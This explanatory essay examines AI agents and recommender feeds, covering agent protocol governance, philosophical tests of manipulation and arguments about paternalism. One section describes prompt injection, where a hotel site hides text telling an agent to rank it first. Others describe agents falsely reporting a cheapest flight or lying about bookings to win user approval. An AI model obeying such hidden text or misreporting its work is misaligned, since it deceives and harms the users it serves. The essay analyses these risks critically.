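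The rules for connecting agents to other services also matter. Most large AI companies have adopted the Model Context Protocol, a technical standard that Anthropic released in 2024 and later gave to an industry foundation. Gamba and colleagues note that anyone can propose changes to the protocol and run their own software with it. But the foundation's governing board consists of companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and has no formal place for users' representatives. In addition, most people use agents hosted by a company that decides which services the agent may contact.

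A product controlled by large companies can still be good. Email providers greatly reduced junk mail with private spam filters, but these replaced public blocklists, whose decisions outsiders could see and challenge. People might likewise be happy with their AI agents for years while losing the means to object if the agents' priorities changed.

### Manipulating the agent

If agents choose what people see and buy, sellers will try to influence the agents. Abdollahpouri and colleagues expect exaggerated product data, synthetic content and prompt injection, where a page contains hidden text that an agent mistakes for an instruction. A hotel's website, for example, might contain invisible instructions to rank the hotel first. Lazar and colleagues concede that no language model is immune to such attacks and that a hijacked agent would have detailed information about its user, but they doubt this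 is clearly worse than the present situation.

It would help in some ways if algorithms targeted a person's AI agent instead of the person. Infinite scroll and autoplay don't work on software that stops when its task is done. Researchers can also run the same agent a thousand times with and without a hidden instruction, which they cannot do with a person. But a trick that worked on a popular agent could affect all its users at once.

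The agent could also manipulate the person it serves. A maker that earned a commission on certain books could tell its agent to argue for them, as Salvi and colleagues did. An agent trained on immediate approval might report that it had found the cheapest flight when it had not.

### Who pays, what the model learns from and who can leave

Stronger AI could therefore increase the power of either side, depending on three conditions.

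| Condition | Favours the platform | Favours the user |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the agent | Advertisers and sellers | The user, or a funder with no stake in the user's choices |
| What the model learns from | Time spent, sales and immediate approval | Results that somebody has checked against the user's aims |
| Whether users can switch | One company holds their history and platforms block rival agents | They can take their preferences elsewhere and rival agents have access |

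Having users pay is not enough to ensure that AI serves their interests. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o about ten months before ChatGPT carried any advertisements, and the problem came from rewarding approval. Many people will also choose a free service. The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT* cites an early 2025 estimate that about 5% of ChatGPT users pay. If paying customers get loyal agents and everyone else gets agents funded by sellers, AI could weaken most users even as it strengthens some.

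Training on checked results is easiest for practical tasks. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a reward based on the airline's records instead of the user's reaction would have removed the benefit of lying about a booking. There is no such record of whether an evening's viewing was worthwhile. A company could ask people the next day whether they were glad they had watched something, which would at least avoid rewarding momentary impulses. But their answers could still be misleading if the agent had changed what they liked.

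The ability to switch gives users some protection when the other two conditions fail, if they notice the failure. Governments can also influence this condition most easily without deciding what people should see. They could require platforms to admit agents that users have authorised, although platforms could fairly object if those agents also collected other people's private posts. Gamba and colleagues propose a legal duty to serve the user, like the one American financial advisers owe their clients, and records that let outsiders inspect what each agent did. The records matter because some automated investment services steered customers through default settings and their choice of funds despite being under such a duty.

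## Which preferences deserve protection and when protection is paternalism

Teachers and friends also change people's tastes, so showing that a feed did so would not show that it wronged anyone. The case for protection needs a test for illegitimate influence. The problem of defining one arises for all eight formal notions of alignment that Carroll and colleagues compared, and philosophers were working on it long before feeds existed.

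A hypothetical viewer, Anna, makes their answers easier to compare. Anna joins TikTok for gardening videos and has no interest in true crime. The system shows her a clip about a murder because similar users watched it. She watches to the end, so the system shows her more. A year later she loves the genre and watches it most evenings.

### Wanting to want something

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting to watch another clip, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. His standard example of a conflict between them is an addict who takes a drug while wishing not to want it. Anna's viewing expresses her own will if she is glad to be a true-crime fan, but if she wishes the craving would go away, recommending more true crime goes against her will, however much she watches.

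Brown (2026) argues in *Recommended Selves* that feeds fail this test by design, because they learn from behaviour, which is poor evidence of second-order desires. The economist Amartya Sen made the underlying point in the 1970s, when he objected to inferring preferences from choices alone. In Brown's illustration, someone watching a smoker light a cigarette cannot tell whether the smoker is enjoying a well-earned reward or feeling ashamed of buying another pack. Similarly, a system that records only that Anna stopped at a clip for twelve seconds cannot tell whether she wanted more like it, thought it a waste of time, hated it, or had looked up because her husband was talking to her.

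"By design" is too strong, because some behaviour is better evidence of people's values than other behaviour. Epstein and colleagues found that what people reposted on X fitted their values fairly well, but what they replied to did not. Feeds can also use signals people give deliberately, such as survey answers. Brown's argument is therefore more convincing against heavy reliance on watch time than against learning from behaviour in general.

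Frankfurt's test can also fail when the same influence shapes both a desire and the person's approval of it. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman imagined a wife whose upbringing taught her to be obedient. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she has a second-order desire to be rid of such disobedient wishes. Under a theory like Frankfurt's, the wish to obey is the one that represents her, although her reluctance looks more like her own. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) concludes that a desire is not trustworthy merely because it is higher-order. If the feed also showed Anna hundreds of fans explaining that true crime keeps women alert and safe, it could produce both her new taste and her approval of it. Bob, the contented conspiracy theorist, would pass Frankfurt's test too.

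People's considered judgements also change without a feed's influence. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the choices over three to five sessions. The 404 people they analysed changed their answer to the same choice about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Some seemed to have simplified their way of deciding, while others varied at random, perhaps because they were tired. A change of mind after reflection deserves more respect than a lapse of attention, but Keswani and colleagues found that the two are hard to tell apart from choices alone. If Anna approved of her new taste on Monday and regretted it on Thursday, we couldn't assume that either answer was her real preference.

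### Sour grapes

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster looks instead at how a preference came about. The title comes from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls the fox's preference adaptive because it has changed to fit the options available. Someone who cared only about satisfying wants would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, even though he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them.

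On this view, if the feed stopped offering Anna gardening videos and she then decided that they were dull anyway, her satisfaction with the feed is poor evidence that it suits her. The comparison is imperfect, because she could still search for gardening videos and may not have noticed that they were gone.

People also adapt on purpose. Someone who moves to a town without an opera house may set out to enjoy folk music, and there seems to be nothing wrong with that. Colburn argues that adaptation is a problem when the influence behind it is covert, meaning that it could no longer explain the preference if the person knew about it. Suppose a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and the audience come out wanting some. If they learned about the frames, they would either reject the desire or find their own reasons for it, so the frames would no longer be the whole explanation.

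This suggests a practical test, which is to tell Anna that the app filled her feed with videos about murders because she had lingered on one. She might reply that this is how she discovered the genre and that she enjoys weighing the evidence. In that case, the app did much the same thing as a friend who lends her a detective novel. But if she is shocked and can think of no reason of her own for watching, she probably never decided for herself that the genre was worth her time.

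Salvi and colleagues did something similar when they told people which ebooks had been secretly sponsored, and found that most still kept their book. On Colburn's account, this does not excuse the chatbot's promotion of the books, because people may have found new reasons to keep a book they first chose because of a hidden influence.

### Hidden exploitation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Persuasion offers people reasons and coercion removes their acceptable alternatives, but in both cases they usually know what is happening. If TikTok's system learned that Anna watches frightening videos when she is anxious, and notified her about new ones at those times, it would be exploiting a weakness. An Australian newspaper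 reported in 2017 that internal Facebook documents described detecting when young people felt "defeated" or "useless". Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements, but did not deny that it could.

According to Susser and colleagues, manipulation harms even the people it benefits. A man whose lifelong bad habit vanished overnight would be pleased, but he might also be confused and suspicious about what had changed him. They accept that a benefit can outweigh this harm, for example when manipulation is the only way to save somebody's life.

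The word "intentionally" is hard to apply when the influence comes from software. A system can find Anna's anxious hours by trial and error without intending anything, and its engineers may not know what it has found. A company that trains software to find whatever holds attention is arguably responsible for the result, especially once someone has pointed it out, but its fault is closer to negligence than to manipulation.

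Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, object that only empirical testing can show that manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy. This is a fair demand if the claim is that the technology makes people worse at making decisions. But if autonomy means deciding for reasons one recognises, a hidden influence that determines a single choice makes that choice less autonomous by definition. Researchers would still have to show that the influence determined the choice.

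The table applies these tests to four versions of Anna's year.

| What happened | Frankfurt's test | Colburn's test | Manipulation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows the feed introduced her to true crime and is glad | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| She knows this too, but wishes she could stop | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| She decided gardening was dull because it had vanished, and is content | Passes | Fails | Passes, since nothing targeted a weakness |
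| The company knowingly used her anxiety without her noticing, and she is content | Passes | Fails if the taste depends on her not knowing | Fails |

A survey about regret could identify the second Anna but would miss the last two, who are content. A regulator could identify the fourth Anna by inspecting what the company's system does, and could ban that method without deciding whether a love of true crime is authentic.

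### Unchecked power

Another theory of freedom concerns the power others have over Anna rather than her tastes. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are free only if nobody has arbitrary power to interfere with them, whether or not anyone uses it. *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology* gives the example of a woman who may vote only with her husband's permission. He lets her vote, but she is still unfree because he could have refused. Similarly, even if Anna's feed suits her perfectly, TikTok could change its ranking tomorrow without asking her.

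The comparison is weaker if Anna can easily leave TikTok, and stronger if all her friends are on it. Published ranking rules, independent audits and the right to use another company's feed would limit TikTok's power over her without requiring anyone to decide what she should enjoy. The same theory also counts against letting an official reorder feeds at will, since that official would have unchecked power over every platform.

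*Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology* argues that freedom requires both the absence of domination and the ability to form and act on one's own values. It gives the example of someone who grew up in a closed religious community and has the money to leave, but whose upbringing has narrowed what they can imagine wanting.

### Technology that trains judgement

Tools can also strengthen the abilities that these theories value. Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* draws on Plato's idea of craft, in which navigators learn to read winds, stars and currents by navigating. It distinguishes technologies that extend human abilities, arrange people's options, imitate their judgement or replace it. Recommender systems arrange options and imitate judgement. They leave the final choice to the user, but the user gets less practice at working out what to look for.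 Anna might learn to weigh evidence by watching true crime but lose the habit of choosing what to watch.

People can also learn about themselves from a feed. Brown cites the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending lesbian and bisexual stories and music. The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to letting algorithms settle what is in our own minds, but Brown replies that the recommendations led House to ask a question, which she answered herself rather than deferring to them.

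People can also misunderstand why a system recommended something to them. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed fills with posts for conservative Muslim women. Farah concludes that she must have been behaving like a conservative, and starts to avoid her conservative relatives. But the system may have chosen the posts because of where she lives. The explanation "people like you watched this" would not help her on its own, because she needs to know whether "like you" refers to her behaviour or her neighbourhood.

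This complicates the case for giving users more control. If House had received only what she asked for, she might never have seen the recommendations that made her wonder. Brown suggests that a system could point out a pattern in someone's viewing and ask whether they want more of it, which would preserve some of the surprise.

### Mill's objection

In 1859 the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may compel a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, though it may advise, warn or plead with people for their own good. He reasoned that adults care more about their own lives than officials do and know far more about them, and that people develop judgement only by using it. He also argued that laws rely on generalisations that may not fit a particular person, and that majorities mistake their own tastes for other people's welfare, as the Puritans did when they suppressed theatre,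 music and dancing.

An official who finds murder stories morbid could easily decide that Anna really prefers gardening. Frankfurt's distinction makes this more tempting, because the official can overrule what she says while claiming to serve what she truly wants. Second-order desires also need not be respectable. Someone might wish they cared less about self-improvement and could enjoy silly videos without guilt.

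But Mill gives the platforms only partial support. He defended choices that are free and undeceived, so his argument does not protect hidden influence. He also feared that people who always followed custom would end up with no desires of their own. He accepted some restrictions on alcohol sellers because they had an interest in encouraging excess, but he opposed limiting the number of pubs just to make drinking harder, because he thought this treated workers like children. By analogy, a government could regulate how companies keep adults watching, but could not set a daily limit on how long adults watch.

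The collective trap is harder to classify as a case for protection or as paternalism. A student who joins TikTok makes it slightly harder for classmates to stay away, so a law against the trap would partly prevent harm to others. Mill thought society should tolerate many diffuse harms of this kind for the sake of freedom. A rule for everyone would also override the students who did not want everyone to leave.

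### Locks, defaults and bans for adults

Some protection enforces a choice that people have already made. For example, most people who were offered limits on their own app use in an experiment by Allcott and colleagues chose to set them. A law requiring apps to offer limits that work would help such people without restricting anyone else. A user's preferences can still conflict if she sets a limit at breakfast and wants to cancel it at 1 a.m. Requiring a day's notice to cancel would give priority to her calmer decision without binding her permanently.

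Defenders of protection also point out that platforms already steer people. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that anyone who designs the setting for a choice influences it, so they may as well try to help. Somebody at TikTok has already decided how Anna's next video will start. The company's default therefore doesn't deserve the respect owed to her own choice, though this does not show that a government's default would be better.

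Defaults can be manipulative if they work without people noticing. Susser and colleagues see nothing manipulative in a nutrition label, but they suspect that a cafeteria is being manipulative if it puts healthy food at eye level to influence people without their noticing. A government could avoid this problem by requiring apps to tell users about a default and how to change it, or to have them choose a setting when they sign up.

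Suppose 100 adults use an app, and only 10% of those who would prefer a different autoplay setting ever change it. The table shows how many end up with the setting they would choose on reflection.

| Rule | If 60 would prefer no autoplay | If 30 would prefer no autoplay |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on autoplay | 60 | 30 |
| Off by default | 64 | 37 |
| On by default, with a right to switch it off | 46 | 73 |

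If 60 people would prefer no autoplay, the ban does almost as well as the default. But the 36 people left with the wrong setting under the default can change it in seconds, whereas the 40 under the ban cannot. A regulator can choose a default without knowing which of Anna's desires are authentic. It needs only a rough idea of what most people would want, which it could get by asking people who have tried both settings.

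The table counts people but doesn't measure how much each gains or loses. If autoplay makes some people lose hours of sleep and turning it back on takes one tap, turning it off by default could be right even if most people prefer it on. A right to switch autoplay off is the easiest measure to defend against the charge of paternalism, because it only adds an option.

A ban for adults needs a stronger reason, such as that hardly anyone would want the design on reflection. Nobody wants a false countdown clock to trick them into buying something, so banning such clocks overrides no considered wish. But some people would knowingly choose infinite scroll. To ban it for them, a government would have to show serious harm to others or reject Mill's principle.

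### Children

Mill excluded children from his principle. A ten-year-old has few settled views about what kind of person to become, so Frankfurt's test is hard to apply. Using a right to switch features off also takes self-control and foresight, which children are still developing. Stricter defaults, and even bans, are therefore easier to justify for children than for adults.

But childhood is also when people learn to choose. If a rule keeps a girl off every feed until she turns 16 and then gives her the full engagement feed, she gets no practice at choosing. The EU's proposed one-hour accounts for 13- and 14-year-olds come closer to a gradual introduction, and limits could loosen further as teenagers get older.

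Parents' interests can also differ from their children's. A gay 15-year-old might learn something from a feed, as House did, and a rule requiring parental consent would give hostile parents a veto. Mill thought the state should make sure every child was educated, but he did not want it to control what most children learned, because he feared that would make everyone alike. By the same reasoning, a government could stop companies from exploiting children's weaknesses while leaving children free to discover interests that neither officials nor their parents would have chosen for them.
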